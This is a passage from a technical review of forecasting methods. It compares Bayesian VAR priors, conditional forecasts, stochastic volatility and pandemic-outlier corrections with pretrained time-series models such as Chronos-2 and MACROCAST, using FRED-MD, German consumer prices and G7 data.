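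The stationary VAR is just as sensitive. With one lag, the model is $y_t = c + \rho y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$, and its forecasts approach the mean $c/(1-\rho)$. The least-squares estimate of this mean is roughly the sample average plus the average monthly step divided by $1-\rho$. If the sample average is 170, the average step is 0.5 and the latest value is 200, then ρ = 0.95 gives a mean of 170 + 0.5/0.05 = 180, and the forecast falls. With ρ = 0.99 the mean is 220, and the forecast rises. With ten years of monthly data, the standard error of ρ is about 0.03, so it is hard to tell even whether the forecast should rise or fall.

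### A prior on the steady state

Economists usually claim to know the long-run mean of a series fairly well, as Villani (2009) points out in *Steady-state priors for vector autoregressions*, but a standard Bayesian VAR gives them no direct way to state it. Villani rewrites the model in deviations from the mean:

$$y_t-\mu = A_1(y_{t-1}-\mu)+\dots+A_p(y_{t-p}-\mu)+\varepsilon_t .$$

The forecaster can now put a prior directly on μ, the steady state to which the forecasts return. In their model of the US economy, Gustafsson and Villani centre the prior on 3 per cent for output growth, 2 per cent for inflation and 5 per cent for the federal funds rate, each with a standard deviation of 0.25 percentage points.

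*Modern Forecasting Models in Action* (Adolfson, Andersson and colleagues, 2007) describes a seven-variable VAR in which Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, used this prior. The 95 per cent prior interval for steady-state inflation was 1.7 to 2.3 per cent, around the bank's target of 2 per cent, and the interval for its policy rate was 4 to 4.5 per cent. A dummy variable allowed different means before 1993, when Sweden still had a fixed exchange rate. The usual random-walk prior would contradict a belief in a steady state, because a random walk has no mean to return to, so the bank centred the prior on the first own lag on 0 for growth rates and 0.9 for interest rates and the real exchange rate.

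With a prior this narrow, the data have little effect on the estimate. If the policy rate has a lag coefficient of 0.9 and quarterly surprises of half a point, fifty quarters of data determine its mean with a standard error of about 0.7 points. If the data alone give a mean of 3 per cent, the estimate moves only from the prior mean of 4.25 to 4.21. The accuracy of the forecasts therefore depends on the prior being right, and the Riksbank's policy rate never rose above 2 per cent from 2009 to 2021.

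Two tests on Swedish data favour the prior. Villani reports substantial gains in accuracy for macroeconomic series. Österholm (2008), in *Can forecasting performance be improved by considering the steady state?*, compared models with and without the prior on data from 1980 to 2004. The prior hardly changed inflation forecasts but significantly improved interest-rate forecasts.

In the test by Adolfson and colleagues, which covered 1999 to 2005, the VAR forecast inflation very well up to six quarters ahead. At longer horizons, it was less accurate than the bank's DSGE model, which is built from economic theory about households and firms. For interest rates more than a year ahead, the VAR was much more accurate than the DSGE model or market forward rates. The test did not include a VAR without the prior, so it does not show whether these results are due to the prior.

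*Real time forecasting for monetary policy analysis*, a study of forecasting at the Riksbank from 2007, found the VAR more accurate than the DSGE model, yet the bank's published forecasts for inflation and the policy rate followed the DSGE model more closely. An earlier version of the study attributes this to the DSGE model's forecasts being easier to interpret and build a story around. Amazon's planners similarly want forecasts they can interpret and explain.

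### Priors on ratios and gaps

For series that keep growing, a forecaster may know little about their future levels but expect the ratio between them to be stable. A sum-of-coefficients prior treats each series as having its own trend, so it also discourages the VAR from correcting an unusual ratio. Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2017), in *Priors for the Long Run*, apply different amounts of shrinkage to trends and ratios. They write the VAR as

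$$\Delta y_t = c + \Lambda\,(Hy_{t-1}) + \text{lagged changes} + \varepsilon_t ,$$

where each row of $H$ forms a combination of the series. With mixer and attachment sales in logarithms, one row might add them, giving their common trend, and another might subtract them, giving their log ratio. The prior pulls every entry of Λ towards zero. For combination $i$ and series $j$, its standard deviation is

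$$\kappa_i\,\sigma_j \,/\, |H_i \bar y_0| ,$$

where $\sigma_j$ is the size of a typical surprise, $\bar y_0$ is the average of the first few observations and $\kappa_i$ sets the tightness. A trending combination usually starts from a large value and gets a tight prior, whereas a ratio gets a loose one.

Suppose mixers start at 1,000 units a month and attachments at 500, surprises are 10 per cent and κ = 1. The prior standard deviations for the two combinations are then:

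| Combination | Sum-of-coefficients prior | Prior for the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Common trend | 0.011 | 0.008 |
| Log ratio | 0.011 | 0.144 |

If attachments respond to an unusual ratio with a coefficient one prior standard deviation from zero, half the gap closes in four to five months under the prior for the long run. Under the sum-of-coefficients prior it takes more than five years. (The scaling fails if both products start with equal sales, because the log ratio is then zero and the prior does not restrain its effect at all.)

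In Gotham, series with identical loadings have the same long-run growth, so the ratio between them stabilizes but need not return to its old value. If attachments have lost 10 per cent relative to mixers, that loss persists in the trend. The same is true of exponential smoothing with a common slope.

Giannone and colleagues designed the prior to prevent a kind of overfitting in which an estimated VAR treats slow random movements as a complicated but predictable path from the starting values to the mean. If the data come from a random walk, the path fitted by a one-lag autoregression accounts for over half of the sample variation about two thirds of the time, however long the sample. In a seven-variable US model, the fitted path implied that someone who knew the coefficients in 1955 could have predicted the long rise and fall in interest rates, and a Minnesota prior with λ = 0.2 barely reduced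 this overfitting.

In tests on US data, with forecasts 1 to 40 quarters ahead for target dates from 1985 to 2013, a model of output, consumption and investment forecast better with the new prior than with the Minnesota prior alone. The improvement was visible from two or three years ahead and large from five years. The new prior also clearly beat the sum-of-coefficients prior for investment, because the ratio of investment to output tends to return to its average.

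Adding labour income, hours, inflation and the federal funds rate made the results less clear. The prior for the long run was still generally better than the other two priors. But for output, consumption and labour income, all three were less accurate than a VAR in differences, which was almost identical to a separate random walk with drift for each series. Most of the shortfall came from forecasts made in the late 1970s, when inflation was at a record high and the models predicted a deep and lasting fall in output that did not happen. When Giannone and colleagues stopped the common trend in inflation and interest rates from affecting any series, the output forecasts improved but the inflation forecasts got worse.

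The ratios also have to be stable in the data. The ratio of consumption to output rose after 1980, although theory predicts that it is stable. A variant of the prior that treats this ratio as a trend improved the forecasts, but that choice relied on having seen the data. The test period contains fewer than three separate ten-year spans, so the results for the longest forecasts are weak evidence. A retailer would find it laborious to choose the combinations by hand for dozens of series, and Giannone and colleagues leave large models to future research.

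### Fixing the path of one series

Amazon's remaining need, using other teams' plans, calls for a conditional forecast: fix the future path of one series and read off the others. Doan, Litterman and Sims (1984) brought the technique to Bayesian VARs. A joint model supplies a baseline forecast for every series and the covariances of the forecast errors. If the plan for series $z$ is $z^*$, the forecast of $y$ becomes

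$$\hat y + \frac{\text{Cov}(y,z)}{\text{Var}(z)}\,(z^*-\hat z) .$$

Suppose the model forecasts a delivery time of 3.0 days next month, with a typical error of 0.25 days. The demand forecast has a typical error of 4 per cent, and the two errors have a correlation of −0.5, so a delivery time one day shorter than forecast goes with demand 8 per cent higher than forecast. If the delivery team plans for 2.5 days, the demand forecast rises by 4 per cent and its typical error falls to 3.5 per cent.

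For a path of several months, the same formula uses matrices that cover every month, so a condition on a late month can also change the forecasts for earlier months.

Treating the plan as certain makes the intervals too narrow. If actual delivery times usually miss the plan by 0.3 days, the typical error in demand is 4.2 per cent, which is larger than without the plan. Guha and colleagues also judge whether each plan is realistic by comparing it with the model's own forecast of the same series. In the example, the plan is two standard deviations from that forecast, which should make a planner doubt it.

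The correlation may not measure the effect of the plan. If deliveries slowed in the past because demand surged, the model would associate slow delivery with high demand and forecast lower demand under a plan for faster delivery. Guha and colleagues attribute the difference between the conditional forecast and the baseline to the plan, which is valid only if other causes don't distort the relationship. For the same reason, Adolfson and colleagues prefer their DSGE model to the VAR for studying alternative interest-rate policies.

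Forecasts that rely on judgement are also hard to make truly conditional on an assumption. The Riksbank long intended its official forecasts to assume a constant policy rate. In two reports in 2005, it published forecasts under this assumption and also under market forward rates, which rose to about 1.5 percentage points above the constant rate within two years. The forecasts for output and inflation were nearly the same under both assumptions. Adolfson and colleagues take this to suggest that the official forecasts had never depended much on the assumed rate.

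### Amazon's test on consumer prices

The published evidence for Gotham comes from forecasts of four US consumer price indices. Guha and colleagues forecast up to six months ahead, starting every quarter from 2011 to 2024. They compared Gotham with Prophet, a widely used single-series model, and with three pretrained neural networks. All the models had default settings. The figures are mean absolute percentage errors (MAPEs).

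| Price index | Gotham | Moirai-MoE | TimesFM | Chronos | Prophet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core (without food and energy) | 0.310 | 0.315 | 0.379 | 0.395 | 0.319 |
| Clothing | 1.265 | 1.323 | 1.265 | 1.396 | 1.920 |
| Food and drink | 0.723 | 0.491 | 0.540 | 0.772 | 0.911 |
| Housing | 0.372 | 0.340 | 0.467 | 0.463 | 0.360 |

Gotham was the most accurate or tied for first on two of the four, but its error for food was 47 per cent higher than Moirai-MoE's. The pretrained models may have been trained on these prices, which would make their errors lower than on new data. The test includes neither exponential smoothing nor a standard Bayesian VAR, so we cannot tell from it what Gotham's extra structure adds. Six months is far too short to test assumptions that matter over five years.

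Guha and colleagues' example of conditioning starts in early 2023, when inflation was high. Without conditioning, Gotham extended recent trends and forecast too slow a fall in inflation. Professional forecasters in a Federal Reserve survey expected core inflation of about 3 per cent within a year. Conditioning on that figure brought the core forecast closer to the actual path. It also changed the forecast for clothing prices, which the survey did not cover, making it worse in the short run and better later. Guha and colleagues credit the survey's success to forecasters' knowledge of expected Fed policy, which Litterman's VAR also lacked in the early 1980s. But this is one episode, apparently chosen with hindsight, and conditioning on a bad survey would have made the forecasts worse.

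### Smoothing with planned inputs

Exponential smoothing can use a plan more simply, as a regressor:

$$y_t = \ell_{t-1} + b\,z_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \ell_t = \ell_{t-1}+\alpha\varepsilon_t .$$

If the model forecasts the logarithm of demand and the coefficient on delivery time is $b = -0.08$ per day, a plan that cuts delivery time by half a day raises forecast demand by about 4 per cent. This method works well for inputs the company controls, such as prices and promotions, and similar products could share one $b$.

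But the equation contains no forecast of $z$, so when the delivery team has no plan, the forecaster needs a second model for delivery times. The equation also leaves out any effect of demand on delivery. Amazon usually has no record of earlier plans as they stood at the time, so the forecaster usually can't train on them to allow for errors in the plans. Guha and colleagues give this lack of records as a reason for not treating plans as ordinary regressors.

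A vector smoothing model can produce conditional forecasts too if it includes correlated errors. Suppose kettles and toasters have the same α and the same error variance, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. If the company commits to selling 50 more kettles a month than forecast, the toaster forecast rises by 25 a month. The toaster forecast would not change if the error covariance matrix were diagonal, like the one de Silva used, and the persistence matrix had no effects between series.

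## FRED-MD and German consumer prices: changing volatility, the pandemic and pretrained models

Economists now commonly test Bayesian VARs on FRED-MD, a free panel of about 126 monthly US series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. It is similar in coverage to the 131 series in Bańbura and colleagues' large VAR. McCracken and Ng, who introduced the panel in 2016, assign each series a transformation that makes it stationary, often a change or a growth rate. The bank also archives the monthly releases, called vintages. The earliest is from August 1999 and has 112 series. A researcher can therefore estimate a model on the figures a forecaster had in October 2008, before statisticians revised them.

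Tests on these data now cover the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. Both caused problems for models that assume surprises have the same typical size every month, as nearly all the models described so far do.

### Error variances that change over time

Suppose surprises have a standard deviation of 1 in half of all months and 3 in the other half. A model with a constant variance estimates a standard deviation of √5 = 2.24. Its 95 per cent intervals then contain almost every outcome in the calm months but only 86 per cent in the turbulent ones. Overall coverage is 93 per cent, close to the intended 95, even though the intervals are too narrow in the turbulent months, when people most need them.

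*Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* found this kind of failure in forecasts for the US, the euro area and Switzerland. Its Bayesian VARs tended to be overconfident, most clearly in the US during the financial crisis and in the euro area during the inflation surge after the pandemic. Simple single-series autoregressions and a no-change forecast with normally distributed errors were generally satisfactory.

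The test works like a series of bets against the forecast probabilities. If the probabilities are right, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance that a stake of 1 ever grows to 20 is at most 5 per cent. A central bank can therefore check the total every month, whereas repeating an ordinary significance test that often would produce too many false alarms. Forecasts more than one month ahead need a correction. The bets also show when a model went wrong, while a test on the whole sample can miss a period of forecasts that were too low if the forecasts were then too high.

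Stochastic volatility lets the variances change. For two series, the VAR's innovations $v_{1,t}$ and $v_{2,t}$ become

$$v_{1,t}=u_{1,t},\qquad v_{2,t}=a\,v_{1,t}+u_{2,t},\qquad u_{k,t}=e^{h_{k,t}/2}\,\varepsilon_{k,t},\qquad h_{k,t}=h_{k,t-1}+\eta_{k,t}.$$

Each $\varepsilon_{k,t}$ has variance one, and the log variance $h_{k,t}$ follows a random walk. The correlation between the two innovations changes over time even though $a$ is fixed. If $a = 0.5$ and $u_1$ and $u_2$ both have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is 0.45. If a crisis then triples the standard deviation of $u_1$, the correlation rises to 0.83.

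The changing variances also affect the coefficients, because noisy months now get less weight. A month with three times the usual standard deviation counts one-ninth as much. But the main benefit is still in the intervals. Chopin and colleagues cite 2011 work by Todd Clark in which stochastic volatility materially improved Bayesian VARs' density forecasts in real time.

Stochastic volatility requires more computation because each equation weights the months differently. The equations can no longer share one matrix inverse, as they do under the conjugate prior, so the forecaster has to simulate the posterior. Carriero, Clark and Marcellino made this feasible for larger systems in 2019 by drawing the coefficients one equation at a time.

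Chopin and colleagues make the simulation more efficient by rewriting the model so that, given the other parameters, the volatility paths of the series are independent and the program can update them in parallel. Successive draws in such a simulation resemble one another, so 1,000 draws may carry only as much information as 50 independent ones. On 15 US monthly series with nine lags, the new method produced about 14 times as much independent information per second about the VAR coefficients as the corrected version of the 2019 method, and 3.4 times as much about the volatilities.

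A second algorithm by Chopin and colleagues updates the estimates as each new month arrives, instead of starting again from the first observation. It gives the marginal likelihood at every date, so a forecaster can see, for example, when a model with more lags starts to do better. It also handles missing values in the final month for series that have not yet been published. But the algorithm must occasionally go back over the accumulated data, so updates get slower as the history grows. The demonstration covers only six series.

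Other models let volatility affect the forecasts themselves, because uncertainty is thought to depress the economy. In *Dynamic Factor Stochastic Volatility-in-Mean VAR for Large Macroeconomic Panels*, Hiraki, Chib and Omori (2026) tested a model of this kind, in which a few common factors drive much of the volatility, on 20 quarterly US series. During the financial crisis, their model gave the better forecasts for more of the variables than a standard VAR with stochastic volatility did. During the pandemic, a version with static factors beat the benchmarks. Different versions did well in the two crises, so a forecaster would have had trouble choosing between them in advance.

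The vector smoothing models described earlier also have constant error covariances. Taking logarithms makes the errors grow with the level of a series, which is often sufficient for sales, but it does not make the errors larger in a crisis.

### The observations of 2020

US unemployment rose from under 5 per cent in March 2020 to over 14 per cent in April. One observation this extreme can largely determine a regression estimate. Suppose a forecaster predicts next month's change in a series from this month's change, using 120 months of data. If 119 of the changes have a typical size of 1 and one has a size of 50, the extreme month gets 95 per cent of the weight in the least-squares slope, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the change in the following month.

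Lenza and Primiceri (2022) proposed a simple repair. They multiply the innovations of all the series by a common factor $s_t$, which is 1 before March 2020. The data determine separate values for March, April and May, after which the factor shrinks back towards 1 at a constant rate:

$$s_{\text{May}+j} = 1 + (s_{\text{May}}-1)\,\rho^{\,j}.$$

If errors in the example are 25 times their usual size in the month after the extreme one, weighting each month by the inverse of its error variance reduces the extreme month's share of the slope from 95 per cent to 3 per cent. If errors are 25 times their usual size in May and ρ is 0.8, they are still 7.3 times their usual size in November, so forecasts made that summer get suitably wide intervals.

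The cruder alternative is to drop the extreme months. Lenza and Primiceri found that this may be acceptable for estimating the coefficients but vastly understates the uncertainty of forecasts made soon afterwards.

Ordinary stochastic volatility has the opposite problem, because it treats a jump in volatility as lasting. The log variance follows a random walk, so one extreme month can widen the forecast intervals for years. Carriero, Clark, Marcellino and Mertens therefore added one-month outliers to the model, so that it can treat a huge surprise as temporary.

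Exponential smoothing needs similar care. With α = 0.3, a ten-point surprise in unemployment moves the level by three points, and the squared errors of a few months in 2020 may largely determine the estimate of α. Sharing one α across series helps little, because the shock hit many of them at the same time.

### Do sparser priors forecast better?

The Minnesota prior shrinks all the coefficients on other series' first lags by the same rule. Sparser priors are designed to pick out the few that matter. The horseshoe prior, for example, draws a separate tightness for each coefficient from a distribution with a very long tail. When the overall scale equals a coefficient's standard error, the prior gives a 20 per cent chance that the estimate is less than a tenth of its least-squares value, and another 20 per cent chance that it is more than nine-tenths. Most coefficients should then end up either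 near zero or barely shrunk.

Cross, Hou and Poon (2020) compared the horseshoe and two similar sparsity-inducing priors with a Minnesota prior whose tightness is estimated from the data. The three sparsity-inducing priors did not produce systematically better forecasts, and Hiraki and colleagues cite this result as their reason for using the Minnesota prior.

One likely explanation is that economic data are not sparse. Suppose employment next month depends on the average of 126 series. Each series has a coefficient of only about 0.008, but together they matter. If a sparse prior keeps only five of them, their average contains five times as much noise as the average of all 126. Gruber and Kastner's simulations are consistent with this explanation. A retailer's data could well be sparse, since sales of mixers may affect only sales of attachments.

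### Pretrained models

A pretrained time-series model is a neural network that has already been trained to forecast on millions of other series. Its parameters are then fixed, so nothing needs to be estimated for a new collection of series. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from Amazon with 120 million parameters. The model scales each series, cuts it into blocks of 16 values, and passes the blocks through two alternating types of layer. One type combines information across dates within a series. The other combines information across series at the same date, but only within groups the user defines. The model outputs 21 quantiles for each future month. If the user puts every series in its own group, the same network forecasts each one separately.

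Ansari and colleagues had few real examples of related series to train the network on, so they made about 12 million artificial ones. They simulated single series from random exponential smoothing models, autoregressions and other processes. They then linked these series, partly through random VARs, with some links acting within the same month and others with a delay. In effect, the network learned to recognise which kind of relationship a new group of series has.

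Adding a series to a group in Chronos-2 adds no coefficients to estimate, which avoids the main difficulty of a VAR. An irrelevant series can still worsen the forecasts, but it cannot cause overfitting in the usual sense.

Grouping raised the model's average improvement over a seasonal naive forecast by 4.1 percentage points on a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks. But some of the grouped inputs were promotions or holidays with known future dates, so the figure overstates what related series alone contribute.

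### Tests on FRED-MD

Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2025) compared several pretrained models with the usual economic ones on FRED-MD. *MACROCAST*, their follow-up, reports that a hybrid of the two approaches consistently improved on either alone. Training the large models further on economic series brought little benefit.

Guerron-Quintana and colleagues (2026) tested Chronos-2 against a Bayesian VAR on small, medium and large sets of FRED-MD series. Chronos-2 was more accurate on average, and its lead was largest in crises. Further training on a short economic sample made it worse in most cases, which they attribute to overfitting. (One of the Chronos-2 researchers, Pablo Guerron of Amazon and Boston College, appears to be the lead author, so this may not be an independent test.)

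The follow-up introduced a much smaller pretrained model with one million parameters, also called MACROCAST. Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar forecast 123 series up to 12 months ahead from every vintage between August 1999 and December 2024. They measured errors against the figures published about six months after each target month, and left out forecasts for January to June 2020. The table shows the median RMSE relative to a one-lag autoregression, or AR(1).

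| Model | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian VAR | 0.991 | 1.017 | 1.013 | 1.029 |
| Factor model | 0.979 | 1.004 | 1.005 | 1.007 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.996 |
| MACROCAST | 0.971 | 0.987 | 0.992 | 0.995 |

MACROCAST beat the AR(1) in about 80 per cent of all combinations of series and horizon. At one month, MACROCAST beat the AR(1) for 86 per cent of the series, and the Bayesian VAR beat it for 53 per cent. At twelve months, the figures were about 75 and 17 per cent.

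The improvement is smaller than these shares suggest. The median error fell by 3 per cent at one month and by half a per cent at twelve. Even at the 10 per cent level, one month was the only horizon beyond the current month at which MACROCAST's lead over the AR(1) was statistically significant for most series. The results also vary widely between series. Each cell below gives the relative RMSE at one and twelve months.

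| Series | Bayesian VAR | Chronos-2 | MACROCAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 0.86 / 1.04 | 0.85 / 0.96 | 0.75 / 0.90 |
| Industrial production | 0.96 / 1.04 | 1.01 / 1.02 | 0.99 / 1.00 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.81 / 1.05 | 0.81 / 0.99 | 0.96 / 1.00 |
| Federal funds rate | 1.56 / 1.13 | 0.87 / 1.01 | 0.86 / 0.99 |

The Bayesian VAR forecast next month's unemployment as well as Chronos-2 did and much better than MACROCAST, but its errors for the federal funds rate were 56 per cent larger than the AR(1)'s.

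The interest-rate result probably reflects the data transformation. The test used FRED-MD's stationary versions of the series, and Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar say this is why their result differs from earlier ones. Bańbura and colleagues kept their series in levels and added a sum-of-coefficients prior, and their large VAR beat the random walk on the same rate. The Bayesian VAR in this test also had a constant error covariance matrix, and it apparently gave the observations of 2020 full weight once they entered the estimation data. It therefore lacked the corrections that economists had already developed for these problems. Those corrections might have closed part of the gap, though they are mainly designed to improve intervals and the table reports only point forecasts.

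MACROCAST's advantage over the AR(1) came mostly around recessions, especially in 2008 and 2009, which agrees with what Guerron-Quintana and colleagues found in crises. In calm years the AR(1) was hard to beat, and it forecast the federal funds rate better than MACROCAST during the steady increases of 2022 and 2023. This may be because a neural network can respond differently to a sudden fall, whereas a linear model uses the same coefficients in good times and bad. The evidence for this explanation is thin, because the test period leaves out the pandemic months and contains only two other recessions.

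### When the training data contain the answers

A Bayesian VAR estimated on data up to 2007 contains no information about 2008 except what its designer builds into the prior, but a pretrained model released in 2025 may have been trained on the months it is used to forecast. Das, Goyal and Yadav, for instance, note that the training data of the first Chronos model included some economic series from the St. Louis Fed's database.

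Revisions cause a less obvious problem, because a model trained on the final figures uses numbers that no forecaster had at the time. Statisticians revise the first estimate of annualized US GDP growth by more than one percentage point on average.

MACROCAST avoids both problems by training in two stages. The first uses only artificial series, about ten million of them, with trends, cycles, sudden breaks and spikes. It takes about a day on one graphics processor. The second stage starts afresh for every vintage:

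1. The program estimates a factor model, several Bayesian VARs and a set of single-series autoregressions on the figures in that vintage.
2. It simulates artificial panels of 400 months from each of them, and makes further panels by joining random stretches of the actual vintage.
3. It trains the network on pieces of these 2,100 panels for about nine minutes, then forecasts.

The simulation is necessary because one vintage contains only a few hundred months of data, far too few to train a million parameters. About a quarter of the simulated panels come from Bayesian VARs. When MACROCAST beats the Bayesian VAR, it is therefore partly using patterns that Bayesian VARs estimated from the same data, so it is more like a combination of the economic models than an alternative to them.

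Some hindsight remains, because the transformations and the list of excluded series come from the full sample, as Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar acknowledge. The designers of the artificial series also knew that the economy had gone through sudden breaks, and deliberately included them. This knowledge is a much weaker form of hindsight than having the answers in the training data, and anyone who designs a VAR today has it too.

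Chronos-2 had no such protection in this test, so its accuracy on past data may overstate how well it would forecast new data. It did best on housing, where its median error at twelve months was 24 per cent below the AR(1)'s, compared with 8 per cent below for MACROCAST. Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar suggest that its broader training data may explain part of that lead. *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage* (2026) uses a version of Chronos-2 trained only on artificial series. Running that version on FRED-MD would show how much of the accuracy depends on real training data.

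A model can also be given the answers when it makes its forecasts. Das, Goyal and Yadav (2026), in *Multivariate Financial Forecasting using the Chronos Time Series Foundation Models*, used Chronos-2 to forecast ten US Treasury yields over the next one and three months. Forecasting the yields jointly instead of separately reduced the average RMSE from 0.187 to 0.042 percentage points. For the ten-year yield, the joint RMSE was 0.034 points, which is less than that yield often moves in a single day. Real forecasts up to three months ahead could hardly be so accurate. Perhaps the program had access to the future values of the other nine yields, although the paper does not describe such an error. Das and colleagues check for answers in the training data by comparing periods before and after 2023, but that check would not detect this problem. Until someone explains the numbers, they are not usable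 evidence for joint forecasting.

### German consumer prices

The German consumer price index provides a more believable comparison of joint and separate forecasts. Ansari and colleagues split the index into 110 product groups and forecast each one 3 and 12 months ahead between 2021 and 2025. They ran Chronos-2 twice, once on each product group separately and once jointly on all the groups in the same broad category, such as food and non-alcoholic drinks.

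The baselines Ansari and colleagues name are all single-series methods: automatically selected exponential smoothing models, automatically selected ARIMA models, and an optimised version of the Theta method, which is closely related to simple smoothing with drift. They say Bayesian VARs are often hard to beat on such data, but do not name one among the baselines.

Chronos-2 was about as accurate as these methods when it forecast each series separately. When it forecast the series jointly, it had lower errors than the smoothing and ARIMA models for most combinations of product group and starting date, at both horizons. Automatic smoothing was the most accurate baseline.

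Both runs use the same network, so comparing them isolates the value of the other series better than most tests in this field do. If the training data included some German prices, both runs would have benefited, so the difference between them should still be fairly reliable, though the comparison with smoothing is less so.

The reported significance level, below 0.001, is too low if it was calculated as though the combinations were independent. Most German prices rose together in 2022, and the test period contains only one such surge. A method that extrapolated the surge slightly better would forecast dozens of product groups more accurately at once.

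The test also cannot show which kind of sharing helped. Energy prices may lead other prices within a category, which would be a lagged effect. Or the network may have used the other products to better estimate the category's inflation rate and seasonality, which is closer to pooling. Ansari and colleagues found that grouping also helped on benchmarks of mostly separate series, particularly those with short histories, so pooling probably explains some of the gain. If so, smoothing with common parameters and shared starting indices might achieve part of that gain with much less computation. The same 110 series would be good data for testing this, along with a Bayesian VAR for each category.

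### Both methods on the same series

Sengupta, Singh and Chakraborty (2025), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting for the G7 countries under Uncertainty Shocks*, ran vector exponential smoothing and a Bayesian VAR on the same data, which none of the tests described so far did. They used monthly data from January 1995 to March 2024 to forecast five series for each G7 country: unemployment, the real exchange rate, a short-term interest rate, the oil price and consumer price inflation. Their Bayesian VAR has a conjugate prior with a sum-of-coefficients component, and also includes four newspaper-based measures of uncertainty. They used the legion package for vector smoothing. The table gives RMSEs, with vector smoothing first and the Bayesian VAR second.

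| Series | Months ahead | Canada | US | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 12 | 0.58 / 0.39 | 0.94 / 0.65 | 0.30 / 0.48 |
| | 24 | 2.61 / 1.32 | 0.99 / 1.31 | 0.88 / 0.38 |
| Real exchange rate | 12 | 4.95 / 2.10 | 4.71 / 2.16 | 0.83 / 0.92 |
| | 24 | 5.91 / 2.97 | 4.90 / 4.59 | 3.81 / 1.46 |
| Interest rate | 12 | 3.74 / 0.34 | 4.24 / 0.56 | 4.24 / 0.62 |
| | 24 | 3.99 / 3.33 | 3.63 / 3.05 | 3.28 / 2.74 |
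| Oil price | 12 | 27.4 / 7.0 | 29.8 / 6.5 | 24.3 / 7.0 |
| | 24 | 56.6 / 7.2 | 54.6 / 12.1 | 52.5 / 6.1 |
| Inflation | 12 | 2.41 / 0.79 | 3.72 / 1.33 | 0.75 / 2.16 |
| | 24 | 4.42 / 1.31 | 4.46 / 3.08 | 4.32 / 2.29 |

The Bayesian VAR was more accurate in 26 of these 30 comparisons, often by a huge margin. (Vector smoothing did have some successes. For Japanese unemployment 24 months ahead, it was the best of all 15 methods in the test.)

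The margins are too large to be a fair measure of the two methods. For the French interest rate at 12 months, the smoothing forecasts have a symmetric percentage error of 200 per cent, the maximum, which happens only when the forecasts are zero or have the wrong sign. Together with the other error measures, this implies forecasts of around −0.5 per cent when the actual rate was about 3.8 per cent. If the forecast started 12 months before the data end, the latest observed rate was already close to 3 per cent. A smoothing model with a reasonable α starts from roughly the latest value, so its forecasts could not be that far off. The fitted model probably had smoothing parameters near zero and extrapolated the long decline in interest rates since 1995.

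The Bayesian VAR was close to a random walk. Sengupta and colleagues tuned its prior separately for each country and horizon. At 12 months, the search selected a single lag for every country except the US, and a very tight prior for all seven. In the usual scaling of this prior, the selected values give a standard deviation of 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 on a series' own first lag, one-twentieth of Litterman's. In 11 of the 14 combinations of country and horizon, the search set to zero the parameter that lets the uncertainty measures affect the forecasts, so these measures probably contributed little.

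Another weakness is that each figure in the table may come from only one starting date. Sengupta and colleagues describe a rolling design, but their error formulas average over the months of a single forecast path. The 24-month paths probably begin just as inflation and interest rates were rising sharply around the world.

Smoothing with α = 1 gives a random-walk forecast, so a well-fitted smoothing model should have come close to the Bayesian VAR at 12 months. The result is a good reason to check a fitted smoothing model against a no-change forecast before using it, but it is weak evidence that Bayesian VARs forecast these series better.
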